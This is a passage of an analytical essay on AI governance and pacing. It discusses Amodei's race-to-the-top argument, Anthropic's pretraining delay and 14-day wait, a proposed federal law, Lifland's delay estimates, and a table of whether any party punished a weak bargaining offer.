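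Amodei believes that competition for staff helps good practices spread, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few did, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice.

A lab that ignored such a practice would lose recruits, even if no other lab set out to punish it. This would solve the problem of getting someone to carry out a punishment, because the recruits would sacrifice nothing by taking the jobs they preferred. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and giving an evaluator a desk is a much smaller concession for a lab than giving up a year's lead.

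Although leading the field makes Anthropic's example more powerful, Amodei concedes that it also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because, in his view, even Anthropic's safety practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires.

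### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Amodei published his second essay on November 30. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It planned to use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. As an experiment, it also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

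Neither measure depended on what rivals did. Anthropic could take both without anyone's consent, and labs that didn't follow would gain ground on Anthropic.

Amodei also outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, let outsiders test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. The government could block training runs or releases that put the public at unacceptable risk. Because the government would enforce these limits from outside, the labs could follow them without having to agree on them among themselves. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes and supports the passages on state rules and liability.

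Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | about 2 weeks for AI that matches top human AI researchers, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

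The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the research continues. Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting period works better because it keeps each new model from immediately helping to build the next one.

Even by Amodei's standard, none of these measures would provide enough time. In his first essay, he hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add a few weeks, and the law's waiting period would add five months at most.

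### Amodei and Lifland on a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable partly because he fears authoritarian states, but also because he thinks that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely. This promise depends on Anthropic's own belief, which no other party can verify or bring about.

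Lifland interprets Amodei as thinking the United States could make the risk very small by slowing down without China. Lifland disagrees because the American lead is short, and he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. A verified slowdown with China, such as Plan A, could give researchers more time.

Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a good objection to pausing alone, but a weaker one to a pause that China also keeps and that both countries can verify. His other two reasons would still apply to such a pause. Amodei doesn't show in *Part 2* that China would refuse a verifiable pause, and Lifland and his colleagues don't claim that it would accept one.

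### Whether anyone punished an offer

The table sets out who had to consent to each step and whether a penalty was attached.

| Step | What it was | Who had to consent | Announced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | a request | the US government | none |
| Embedded evaluators | unilateral commitments | each lab and its evaluators | none |
| Limits among labs in democracies | an offer without specific terms | the labs, with government help | none |
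| US-China dialogue and alert channel | a mutual promise to talk and warn | both governments | none |
| White House Accord | a joint voluntary promise | six companies and the White House | none, though legislation could follow |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | unilateral acts | Anthropic alone | none |
| Amodei's proposed law | a proposal | Congress and the president | the government could block training or release |

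Nothing in the public record looks like punishment of a deviant offer. No party publicly proposed how to divide compute or how fast each lab could develop AI, so there was no expected offer to deviate from.

The Accord may be the closest example of a weaker counterproposal. Two weeks after Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, the White House offered audits and internal controls instead. Anthropic signed anyway, and later slowed down further on its own. If labs had been enforcing a norm against weak proposals, we would expect Anthropic to have held out for a stronger one. But the government has great power over Anthropic, so we can infer little from its signature about how it would treat a weak offer from another lab.

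On September 8, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. China rejected the accusation but continued the AI dialogue, according to Huxiu. The accusation wasn't an offer, though, and China may have responded in some other way.

Consumers, rather than a rival, sued the labs after Amodei made an offer. Their lawsuit is a poor substitute for Shaked's threats because it discourages fair offers as much as greedy ones.

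A few months of public events can't rule out that private threats influenced the parties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together for weeks before the public knew, and the American and Chinese negotiators met in private. If a party made a greedy proposal and the others rejected it, outsiders might never hear of it. If every party expected to be punished for such a proposal, none would have made one.

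The compliance stage has also barely begun. The Accord's first deadline is December 31. If one of the six companies has no auditor by then, how the White House and the other five respond will be an early test of how seriously they take their promise. Testing the bargaining theory will take longer, because the labs would first have to negotiate a specific limit, and then one of them would have to ask for a looser one.
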